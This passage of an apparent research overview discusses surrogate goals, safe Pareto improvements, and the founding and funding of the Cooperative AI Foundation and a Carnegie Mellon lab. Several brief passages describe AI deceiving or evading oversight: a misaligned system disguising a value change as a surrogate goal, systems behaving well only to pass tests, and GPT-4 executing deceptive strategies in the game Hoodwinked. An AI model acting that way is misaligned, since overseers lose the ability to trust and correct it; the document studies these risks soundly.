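Some research at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) tries to make conflict less harmful rather than less frequent. One example is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target that goal instead of something that really matters. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares the surrogate goal to a honeypot, or decoy.

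In an example from Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. A surrogate goal could protect him as follows:

1. Bob chooses an outcome that does him no harm but costs Alice as much as the advertisements, such as Alice burning $100 of her own money.
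2. He makes his agent care as much about preventing the burning as about preventing the advertisements.
3. He gives Alice good reason to believe that the agent really has this new goal.
4. Alice threatens to burn the money instead of running the advertisements. Her threat is as likely to work as before.
5. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

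Suppose that conflict occurs 20 per cent of the time and Bob loses 100 each time, so his expected loss from conflict is 20. If he loses only 1 when Alice carries out a threat against the surrogate goal, his expected loss from conflict falls to 0.2, even though conflict is as frequent as before. The surrogate goal does not protect him from extortion, because he still loses whatever his agent gives up when it yields to a threat.

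Alice has no reason to change her threat if both options are equally hard for her. Clifton therefore makes the surrogate goal slightly easier to threaten. The table uses the payoffs from his agenda and lists the target's real payoff first and the threatener's second. If there is no threat, both get 0.

| | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat against the true goal** | −5, 5 | −10, −2 |
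| **Threat against the surrogate goal** | −5, 5 | 0, −1.9 |

The target's agent acts as if it would lose 10 by refusing either threat, so it is equally likely to refuse either one. The threatener prefers to threaten the surrogate goal because it loses 1.9 rather than 2 by carrying out that threat. If the target refuses, the target actually loses nothing.

Reducing the threatener's loss when the target refuses could also make threats more common, but here the effect is small. If the target refuses with probability *r*, threatening the true goal has an expected value of 5(1 − *r*) − 2*r* for the threatener, which is positive when *r* is below about 71.4 per cent. For the surrogate goal, the cutoff is about 72.5 per cent. The surrogate goal therefore creates new threats only when the threatener expects a refusal rate between these two figures.

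### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents play a game that leaves every party at least as well off as its default play would. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formally defined the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They call the outcome of the original game Π(Γ) and the outcome of the changed game Π(Γˢ). The change is a safe Pareto improvement if every player's payoff is certain to be at least as high from Π(Γˢ) as from Π(Γ). Establishing this doesn't require knowing what either outcome will be or how likely each one is.

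In the main example, two countries want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament appoints a commission of experts to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other loses 5, so both commissions will choose to arm. The first column of payoffs in the table shows what can happen next.

| | Both countries armed | Neither country armed: real payoffs | Neither country armed: payoffs the commissions use |
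|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| **Only the first demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both armed countries demand the desert, they go to war. The parliaments can improve on this by telling their commissions to raise no armies and to treat a clash of demands as being as bad as war. The commissions then weigh the same payoffs as before and should make the same choices. If they would have started a war, they now clash without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the payoffs do not change.

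Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed rival and gain 5.

One possible default is the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each armed commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country expects a payoff of 0.75. The new instructions raise that payoff to 1. The parliaments do not need this calculation, because the new instructions cannot leave them worse off, whatever the commissions choose.

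Two parties could try to avoid conflict more directly by agreeing on a split. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) identifies disagreement about what would happen without a deal as the obstacle. Suppose both companies in the earlier contract example expect their own agent to win $7 million. Neither will then accept an equal split of $5 million each, although they cannot both be right. Even a company that expects less has a reason to claim that it expects more. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem because the companies do not have to agree on a forecast or on what would be fair.

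The change need not remove all the harm. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9. They construct an agreement that moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a crash gives each driver −2 and a driver who wins still gets 5. Because this halves all the differences between payoffs, the drivers should choose as they did before. If both refuse to swerve, the agreement makes them crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise swerve. For some of the other outcomes, one driver pays the other.

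Other versions take effect only after talks have failed. Two agents could bargain but agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, much like the trusted simulator described earlier. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study programs that "renegotiate" when their original demands would lead to a bad outcome. Suppose one AI system demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they could keep their demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to take control without using the device, which would make the resulting conflict much less destructive.

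### What the proposal assumes

Safe Pareto improvements rely on the agents behaving in the changed game as they would have behaved in the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how agents behave. The first is that agents never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and that removing such actions from the game does not affect their other choices. The second is that agents play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

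Both assumptions are reasonable for an agent that cares only about the payoffs in its instructions, but less so for people or for AI systems that behave like people. For example, a commission that knows war is impossible may demand the desert more readily, even if instructed to treat a clash as a war.

The parties also need to see each other's instructions and be sure that those instructions are binding. Human commissions might sign public contracts, but an AI system may have no single place where its goals are written down, so it would have to show them through its actions, possibly by giving up some of what it really wants. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies commitments that others can check after the event. The players first promise which real actions will follow from each result of a symbolic game, then play the game, which has no consequences of its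 own. This reduces what they need to know about each other's inner workings, but they still need something to make them keep the promise.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario, then compared how often it gave in to the ordinary threat when it had no surrogate goal and how often it gave in to the surrogate threat when it had one.

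Simply telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better, and about equally well. One trained the model further on examples of the right behaviour. The other used three separate prompts, in which the model first checked for a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version. The final prompt didn't include the surrogate threat, so the model could not refuse merely on the grounds that the original threat was harmless. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour.

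These results show that the required behaviour is possible in a simple setting, but the experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before running the tests. The threats were also fixed text, so the study could not show whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threats.

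### Would the parties want one?

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off than the default, but each party may still worry that agreeing to it will encourage others to bargain harder. Just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks, agents that expect conflict to do them less harm may raise their demands. In the example with Alice and Bob, suppose the surrogate goal makes Bob's agent more stubborn, and conflict becomes three times as frequent. Bob's expected loss is 0.6 if threateners target the surrogate goal, still far below the original 20, but it rises to 60 if they ignore that goal and attack his business.

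In its current agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two rules that could prevent this. Under the first, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. Under the second, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that always demands 60 per cent follows the first rule but breaks the second if it would have demanded 50 per cent with that knowledge. Researchers have not settled which rule is necessary.

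The target's bargaining position can also suffer if the surrogate goal is too attractive to threaten. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), this happens when the threatener gets a higher payoff from carrying out the surrogate threat than the original one. The target may find it hard to get the balance right, since, according to *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, either side may not fully know how attractive the two threats are, partly because the threatener may keep its costs private. Clifton adds that an agent might adopt another surrogate goal to protect the first, then another to protect that one. If each new goal has to be more tempting to threaten than the last, the target could concede much more than it would with a single surrogate goal.

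There may also be several safe Pareto improvements that favour different parties. Choosing between them is a new bargaining problem, which could also end in disagreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found conditions under which each party would prefer to use the same improvement, one that leaves no party worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other side's demands. The result assumes that the parties commit independently and can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances. It also assumes that they don't expect those who refuse the arrangement to punish those who accept it.

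Oesterheld has pointed out a different gap in the argument. Showing that a surrogate goal is better than Bob's default does not show that it is better than every alternative, such as committing his agent never to give in to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this commitment hurts Alice, whereas a surrogate goal does not. Alice therefore has less reason to resist a surrogate goal, but Bob may still prefer the commitment if he expects her to back down.

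Research on these methods could also do harm. Clifton warns that a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more common and more effective. He also cites the argument that some Cold War strategists did more harm than good by applying idealised models of rationality too literally.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now agrees that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. It favors working on them early because people or early AI systems might rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, the surviving system could not get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult people, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.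 The risk depends on how well the developer defines the exception, because a misaligned system might try to pass off some other change to its values as a surrogate goal.

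## How the two groups founded and funded a field together

By the end of 2020, each aim had a research agenda. Over the next year, supporters of the two aims worked together to set up a foundation and a university laboratory. The money came from Macroscopic Ventures, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), which took advice from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR).

### The 2020 workshop

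The NeurIPS workshop for which Dafoe and colleagues wrote their agenda took place on 12 December 2020. Its nine organisers included Dafoe, Thore Graepel, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Dario Amodei and the game theorist Vincent Conitzer. *Workshop*, the event's abstract (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), briefly made the case for cooperative AI as a general social benefit.

The programme also included research on conflict. James Fearon, whose account of war both agendas use, gave one of the keynote talks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* lists Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper on safe Pareto improvements, along with papers on a program that played the board game Diplomacy and on voting in the Israeli parliament. Oesterheld had been a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) from 2016 to 2018, according to its *Team* page, and CLR counted the paper among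 its public research for 2020. The programme therefore brought together researchers with the two aims five months before anyone announced a foundation.

### CLR's plans and its new funder

Four days before the workshop, the Center on Long-Term Risk published its plans for 2021. It wanted to "build a field around bargaining in artificial learners", using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. It hoped to draw on machine-learning researchers and on longtermists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. CLR then had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff.

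CLR was also considering two larger projects, a separate machine-learning lab and a university institute. The lab would research the safety of multi-agent systems and might attract people who would not apply to CLR itself. CLR thought the institute would be "more prestigious" than an independent organisation and would attract different kinds of researchers, but would have less freedom to choose its research. CLR had already contacted several universities, and one possible subject for the institute was the overlap between decision theory and AI.

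Some CLR staff had by then begun advising CERR on its grants. Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded CERR in 2019, and all four had links to CLR. Vollmer co-founded CLR in 2013 and left its staff in June 2020. Kestenholz worked there part-time as an operations analyst until 2020. According to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, Donnelly chaired its board in 2021, and Althaus sat on the board until Vollmer replaced him that December.

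CLR also depended on CERR for money. In late 2020 CLR reported that CERR had agreed to contribute roughly its "fair share" of CLR's costs, which would not cover all of them. A year later CLR had enough in reserve for about nine months of spending. It credited its good financial position mainly to CERR and warned that it might have serious difficulty continuing its work without that support. CLR's advice to CERR was therefore not independent, though that does not make it bad advice.

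CERR's equity grew from around $45 million in late 2020 to $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, according to estimates on the EA Forum, with most of it in assets that CERR could not quickly sell. By July 2022 the estimate had fallen to around $200 million. A $15 million commitment would have been a third of CERR's equity in late 2020, but about 4 per cent in late May 2021.

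The new wealth may help explain how quickly the funding grew. In December 2020 CLR still thought it needed to do more of its own research on bargaining before it could greatly expand its grants in that area. Five months later CERR committed more than eight times CLR's annual budget.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The *Nature* commentary of 4 May 2021 announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), and CERR committed $15 million to the foundation. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), CERR did so partly on CLR's recommendations. In that account, CLR does not say who first proposed the foundation or how much weight CERR gave the advice.

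Three CLR staff also formed a transition team to set up the foundation. Lewis Hammond, a doctoral student at Oxford who had been a CLR summer fellow in 2021, later joined them and is now CAIF's research director. At the start of 2022, CLR's operations staff still had to find a long-term way to run CAIF's operations.

CAIF has since built up its own staff. In May 2026 it listed 11 people, with Hammond in charge of research and David Norman as managing director. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker would become the foundation's first chief executive that October. She came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where she had worked on strategy.

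CLR had a reason to support a broad field even though its own concern was narrow. In its review of 2021, it wrote that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research and training more people, or not robust enough to carry out yet. Some of its staff also worried that attempts to shape the far future could have large unintended effects. An organisation in that position has few specific projects to pay for, so helping more researchers learn about the problem first makes sense.

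CLR called itself "ambivalent" about its progress in advising CERR. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but said it had failed to compare cause areas and promising interventions systematically. Instead, it had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through people it already knew.

This admission means that CLR had not shown, even by its own standards, that CAIF was the best use of $15 million. CLR could still defend the choice, because very few people were working on these problems in 2021 and an adviser who knew most of them would have heard of most of the good opportunities. But relying on contacts favours people who already share the adviser's outlook, and a systematic search might have found better projects outside that circle.

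### A laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

CAIF's first major grant was $500,000 to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), led by Conitzer. CERR would provide another $3 million, according to CAIF's *Announcements* page. CERR made that commitment in September 2021, again partly on CLR's recommendation. CLR says it also helped set up the lab.

CERR provided $3 million of the lab's $3.5 million directly. It was also CAIF's founding donor, so it probably paid for the rest as well. Although the lab formally had two funders, most likely only one independently decided that it was worth funding.

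FOCAL aims to develop foundations of game theory that suit advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. Standard game theory fits some of these agents poorly because it usually assumes that players cannot read each other's code or prove what they will do. Theory that covers such agents is needed both to benefit society generally and to prevent catastrophic AI conflict.

The lab closely resembles the university institute that CLR had wanted in 2020, although CLR did not describe it as the result of that plan. It also has close ties to CLR through its assistant director, Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and Conitzer's co-author. Oesterheld advises CLR and mentors its summer fellows, and in 2021 he received a scholarship from the CLR Fund, which makes grants to individuals and research projects.

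FOCAL shows a strength and a weakness of CLR's reliance on its network. Conitzer was an obvious choice because he was an established professor who had already published on one of CLR's main ideas, but CLR would also have found him without searching widely.

### The trustees

In May 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) named Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Amodei and Donnelly as its five prospective trustees. The first four had helped organise the 2020 workshop, and Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield had also written the *Nature* commentary with three colleagues. Donnelly was the link to the funder and to CLR. By May 2026 CAIF listed six trustees. The table gives each person's main position, in 2021 for Amodei and Donnelly and in 2026 for the others.

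| Trustee | Proposed in 2021 | Listed in 2026 | Main position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillian Hadfield | Yes | Yes, as chair | Professor, Johns Hopkins University |
| Allan Dafoe | Yes | Yes | Google DeepMind |
| Eric Horvitz | Yes | Yes | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | No | Head of the AI company Anthropic |
| Ruairi Donnelly | Yes | No | Co-founder of CERR and chair of CLR's board |
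| Thore Graepel | No | Yes | Google DeepMind and University College London |
| Jesse Clifton | No | Yes | Grantmaking officer, Macroscopic Ventures |
| Audrey Tang | No | Yes | Cyber ambassador, Taiwan |

The Charity Commission's register for England and Wales, *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, shows that Hadfield, Dafoe and Horvitz became trustees on 30 June 2021. Clifton joined on 6 June 2025, three weeks after a "Feng Tang", who is presumably Audrey Tang. Amodei, Donnelly and Graepel were not on the register in January 2026, so Graepel probably joined between then and May. Hadfield was still chair in September 2026.

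Clifton has ties to all three organisations. He wrote CLR's research agenda, was its executive director and still sits on its board. By March 2022 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) was listing him as a seminar speaker affiliated with both CLR and CAIF. He now works for the foundation's main donor, which makes him the trustee with ties to both the donor and CLR, as Donnelly was before him.

Amodei's place on the first list reflected another connection through CERR, a small nonprofit that in 2021 was backing both his company, Anthropic, and a charity whose board he was expected to join. CLR included the Anthropic investment among the decisions that CERR had based partly on CLR's recommendations. According to the EA Forum, CERR took part in Anthropic's first two main funding rounds, Series A and Series B.

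These ties do not give the donor's side control. It had only one of the five prospective trustees, and it has one of the six current ones. Three of the five trustees in 2021 had co-written the *Nature* commentary, as have four of the six since Graepel joined. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* credits him with co-writing two papers that launched the field. To win a vote to put catastrophic conflict ahead of everything else, Clifton would need to persuade at least some of the other trustees.

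A donor can influence a charity without winning votes, because the charity's leaders may hope for more money later. Donors can also influence a charity before it has a board, by deciding which kind of organisation to fund. CERR and CLR were involved at that stage, and probably had the most influence then.

### What the organisations told the public

CAIF's original mission was to support research that would improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI systems "for the benefit of all of humanity". CERR used the same words in a statement on CAIF's website. CERR described itself as a nonprofit that enabled and coordinated research on how to improve the quality of life of future generations. Neither the mission nor the statement mentioned conflict or suffering.

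The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was much more specific about its own purpose, saying in its review of 2021 that it worked on the worst-case risks of advanced AI "in order to reduce the worst risks of astronomical suffering". CAIF said in its 2021 announcement that CERR was paying, but not that CLR had recommended the commitment. CLR reported its recommendation a few months later, in its review.

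The two statements are compatible. A war between powerful AI systems would be a disaster for humanity, so a foundation working for everyone's benefit has good reason to help prevent one. The broad wording also let people support CAIF for different reasons. Someone who hoped for better pandemic treaties and someone who feared extreme threats could both endorse it without agreeing on which problem mattered more.

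CAIF later shortened the phrase to "the benefit of all". Without the word "humanity", it could also cover animals and sentient AI systems, which matter to many people who worry about s-risks. But CAIF says the phrase highlights that some advances in cooperative AI may not be good for everyone, so the foundation has to consider different perspectives and values.

In a 2026 job advertisement, the donor, Macroscopic, listed three areas of work. The first is AI, including governance, policy, the welfare of AI systems and cooperative AI. The second is long-term risks to society from fanatical ideologies and malevolent people, and the third is animal welfare. Macroscopic had a team of 14 and expected to spend up to $100 million on grants and investments that year.

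According to the EA Forum, Macroscopic tries to reduce existential risks from conflict partly through cooperative AI. This is close to the conflict-reduction aim, although it refers to existential risks in general rather than to s-risks. Macroscopic's interest in malevolent people also overlaps with the work of CLR, which made malevolence its second focus area for 2021 after Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote about it in 2020. But Macroscopic also makes grants for animal welfare and AI governance, which go well beyond CLR's research on conflict.

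CERR may not have had all of these priorities in 2021. It was then only about two years old, and its public statement was brief. The EA Forum's description dates from 2026, so it is better evidence of why Macroscopic supports the field now than of why CERR first did.

### The communication guidelines

CLR had an agreement about how to discuss s-risks in public. Around 2019, it worked with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving, on two sets of guidelines for discussing astronomical stakes. The guidelines included requests for both sides.

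Beckstead's guidelines advised longtermists in general to draw attention to beliefs and priorities that matter to people who focus on s-risks. CLR's guidelines advised people who focus on s-risks to discuss pessimistic views of the long-term future in a nuanced way. Writers could do this by stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation between people with different values, concentrating on practical questions where possible, and anticipating misunderstandings.

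CLR planned to review the costs and benefits of the guidelines at the end of 2020 but postponed the review until 2021. After talking to Open Philanthropy staff, it extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It had not had as much time for the review as it wanted, so it planned a more thorough one.

The guidelines do not show why CAIF chose its wording. They predate the foundation by about two years, and they concerned how longtermists and people focused on s-risks should write about the far future. A simpler explanation is that Dafoe and colleagues had already defined the field in terms of joint welfare, and the benefit of humanity is a natural way to express that goal in a mission statement.

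The guidelines could still have had an indirect effect. CLR was committed to them while three of its staff were helping set up CAIF, and those staff may have preferred moderate language out of habit. Showing this would require drafts of the mission statement or an account from someone who helped write it.

The guidelines also didn't stop CLR from talking about suffering. In 2021 it ran two introductory seminars on s-risks, each with about 15 participants, and it used the term throughout its public review. It also considered reaching a wider audience through podcasts and public talks once it had revisited its communication strategy.

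### What each side gained

Neither CLR's review nor CAIF's announcement presents the arrangement as an exchange, so the benefits to each side are a matter of inference.

Money was the clearest gain for supporters of the broad-benefit aim. The 2020 agenda had argued for a new field, and the $15 million let a charity start building one. CLR's staff also did practical work that busy professors and laboratory researchers would otherwise have had to do or delegate.

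They may also have gained some urgency. The 2020 agenda made a broad case for research without ranking the problems. CAIF took a longer view, giving priority to improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support, and it judges activities by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. These three criteria are common in effective altruism, to which both CLR and CERR had ties, so the criteria may have come from the donor's side, although Dafoe and the other trustees could have chosen them unprompted.

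By 2026 both groups saw the work as urgent, whereas only one had before. When Fernández Ashman announced the new chief executive, Hadfield said the need for AI that achieves cooperation with and for humans had become "increasingly urgent" as systems grew more powerful. She wanted CAIF to speed up and expand its work.

CLR and its donor gained scientific standing and reach. CLR had wanted the prestige of a university, and within a year it had helped create a lab at a leading university for computer science. CAIF's trustees included Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and its current advisers work at organisations such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford. Researchers who might never have applied to a small charity devoted to preventing astronomical suffering could now work on bargaining and commitment as part of an ordinary academic career.

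There are early signs that the new connections were useful to CLR. Its staff wrote a paper with Dafoe that two NeurIPS workshops accepted in 2021, and CLR reported that it had begun to collaborate with people in the field. It was also trying to define differential progress on cooperation, and hoped that CAIF would use the results when designing benchmarks. CAIF later adopted differential progress as a policy, and CLR may have influenced that decision.

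The partnership also had drawbacks for both sides. CLR gave up control over much of the work, since Conitzer runs the lab and most of CAIF's trustees come from outside CLR. Supporters of the broad-benefit aim came to rely on one donor with its own priorities. That reliance may be weakening, because CAIF has begun to work with other funders, as its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* shows.

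## Where the two aims recommend different research

The partnership made most sense if more cooperative AI would be good by everyone's standards. In March 2021, two months before the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) launched, Clifton wrote an overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) that called greater cooperativeness in powerful AI systems "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future".

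If this strong claim is true, someone who hopes for better pandemic treaties, someone who fears human extinction and someone who fears astronomical suffering should all welcome more cooperative AI. The claim fails if progress towards one of these goals sets back another. Even if it holds, the three may want to fund different projects, because a project can be good for all three and still be a poor choice for some of them.

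### Is it easier to prevent only the worst?

In the same overview, Clifton gave a reason for working on catastrophic conflict directly. Preventing it should be easier than achieving cooperation in general, which requires preventing such conflict and also securing many other things, such as better contracts and safer roads.

In the destructive version of the earlier contract example, a breakdown cost the two companies 10 in lost surplus and 2,000 in damage from threats. Agents that walked away from every difficult negotiation without hurting anyone would still lose the 10 but avoid the 2,000. They would satisfy someone who cared only about destructive conflict, but not the companies they represent. Safe Pareto improvements are similarly limited, since they make conflict less harmful without making it less frequent.

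Clifton raised two counterarguments. The first is that working directly on a narrower goal may not be the best way to reach it. If ordinary and catastrophic bargaining failures have the same causes, researchers may learn the most from ordinary negotiations, which are common and easy to study.

The other counterargument, as noted earlier, is that restraining a misaligned system may be harder than preventing the misalignment.

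Clifton still thought the direct approach was worth trying, partly because so few people had tried it that early projects would teach researchers a lot. This is a good reason to start, but it weakens as results come in.

One direct approach in the overview is collaborative game specification. Before bargaining, AI systems agree on an explicit model of their situation, including how likely each side is to be bluffing. They then use the model to reach a deal. This could prevent a disaster caused by one side wrongly dismissing a threat, though it would not help if the parties had already made incompatible commitments. For two companies sharing vans, the extra work may cost more than an occasional failed deal.

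*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives two conditions that must hold for such work to matter. First, AI systems must be liable to fight even when fighting harms them. Second, either aligning the systems with their overseers must not be enough to prevent conflict, or researchers must be able to make conflict less likely even if alignment fails.

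They suggested that developers might still influence a system that later became misaligned. A rough change to its early training could make it less spiteful before it learned to behave well just to pass its tests. They tentatively favoured research on bargaining methods that keep aligned systems from locking in catastrophic decisions, and on how preferences for conflict, such as spite, arise. Bargaining research could also help ordinary negotiators, who would gain much less from research on the origins of spite, so a funder with the broad-benefit aim would probably rank the research on spite lower.

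### Human survival as a separate concern

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine 29 directions for AI research and how each might help humanity survive. Their report has something in common with each side. They completed it in June 2020, after Clifton's agenda and before that of Dafoe and colleagues.

Critch and Krueger focused on extinction because it is a relatively concrete outcome and almost everyone wants to avoid it. Their central concept is prepotent AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of people could stop. People can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and oxygen levels, but machines can work under the sea or on Mars. A prepotent system could therefore kill everyone as a side effect of changing the environment, without conflict or malice.

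Like Dafoe and colleagues, Critch and Krueger looked beyond one AI system serving one person. They expected people to copy any useful system many times, so a catastrophe could come from many systems interacting. They also expected people with different politics and interests to demand a say in how powerful AI is governed. Helping these people oversee AI together could weaken the incentive to race and restrain individuals who take unusual risks.

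Critch and Krueger's concern with catastrophe brings them closer to CLR, but the catastrophe they wanted to prevent was human extinction. That would include a case where an AI system painlessly killed everyone and then created nothing that could suffer. A strongly downside-focused person would consider many other outcomes worse, such as one where humanity survived but rival AI systems created vast numbers of suffering minds to carry out threats. Critch and Krueger did not claim that survival was all that mattered, and said that leaving out other issues was no judgement on their importance.

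They were also wary of the research they described. They listed possible side effects for every research direction, and said that leaving out the directions with potential harms would have produced "a very empty document". One of their three examples of an ability that could make AI prepotent is social acumen, the skill to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. An AI system would need much of the same understanding to help nations negotiate a treaty.

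Later that year, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for its helpfulness to existential safety. He admitted that his scores were subjective, but they show that someone worried about human survival could doubt the value of one of cooperative AI's main methods.

### Two projects

Which research is more valuable depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe it might prevent. Suppose a funder can support one of two projects. Project A improves everyday negotiations and adds 100,000 units of benefit a year. Project B does nothing for everyday negotiations but cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.0010 to 0.0008.

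If the catastrophe would cost *L* units, Project B is worth 0.0002*L* a year, which equals Project A's 100,000 when *L* is 500 million. A funder should choose B if they expect a larger loss than that, and A if they expect a smaller one. Everyone would still consider both projects good.

Suppose Project A also raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.0001, perhaps because the same results help agents make threats. Its value falls to 100,000 − 0.0001*L*. The projects now tie when *L* is about 333 million, and A does more harm than good when *L* is above 1 billion. Someone who puts *L* at 600 million would think A worthwhile but B better, while someone who puts it at 2 billion would want to stop A.

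If Project A instead lowered the chance by 0.0001, it would be good for any value of *L*, and the value of *L* at which the projects tie would rise to 1 billion. Clifton's claim would then hold for A. Whether A is robustly valuable therefore depends on whether it makes a rare event slightly more or less likely.

In these figures, a unit of suffering and a unit of lost happiness have equal weight. Suppose *L* is half suffering and half lost happiness, and Project A's everyday benefits relieve no suffering. A person who gives suffering nine times as much weight as lost happiness counts the loss as 9 × 0.5*L* + 0.5*L* = 5*L*, so every threshold falls to a fifth of its previous value.

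| | Equal weights | Suffering weighted nine times |
|---|---|---|
| **Tie if A has no effect on the risk** | 500 million | 100 million |
| **Tie if A raises the risk by 0.0001** | 333 million | 67 million |
| **A does net harm above** | 1 billion | 200 million |

Weighting suffering more heavily does not always favour Project B. If half of A's benefit were also relief of suffering, the weight would multiply A's benefit by five as well, and the thresholds would return to their original values. If the catastrophe were a painless extinction, none of *L* would be suffering, so the extra weight would not increase it.

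The thresholds also depend on numbers that nobody knows. If Project B cut the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth as much, the first tie would move from 500 million to 5 billion. Researchers can check whether Project A improves negotiations by counting deals, but they cannot observe a small change in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The best available evidence for that change is indirect and comes from studying what particular skills allow agents to do.

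### Modelling others

An agent with theory of mind can work out what others know, believe and want. Dafoe and colleagues put this ability at the start of their agenda, and it could also prevent some of the conflicts that worry Clifton. A system that understands its rival is less likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack or a real commitment for a bluff.

The same understanding helps an agent deceive. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, explains that to mislead someone deliberately, an agent has to know that the other can hold a false belief, and then plan to create one. The review cites work by Hagendorff in which GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies but an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. In the game *Hoodwinked*, "killers" controlled by GPT-4 escaped detection more often than those controlled by smaller models. The review leaves open whether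 size, memorised data or training methods explain the improvement.

Modelling others also helps the target of a deception. According to *AVCORP* (2026), an agent that wants to detect deception must ask what another player believes, and what that player wants it to believe and why. Better modelling on both sides might therefore leave liars no better off. But *Hoodwinked* suggests that the more capable player may gain if the skill spreads unevenly.

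*EnactToM* (2026) tested how well AI agents use theory of mind when acting together in a simulated environment. On its hard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 3.0 per cent when the agents shared a goal and 3.7 per cent when they also had private goals. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3.0 and 9.3 per cent, while some other models did worse with private goals. When the agents only shared a goal, they usually failed because a useful fact never reached the right partner. Agents with private goals also had to decide whether to share the fact.

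A funder with the broad-benefit aim has reason to address both kinds of failure, because both occur in traffic and business. A funder with the conflict-reduction aim has more reason to be selective, because understanding a target also helps a threatener choose the most effective threat. Such a funder might prefer tools that let agents confirm particular facts without learning everything about each other. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations as examples of advances that may favour honest communication over deception.

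### Making binding commitments

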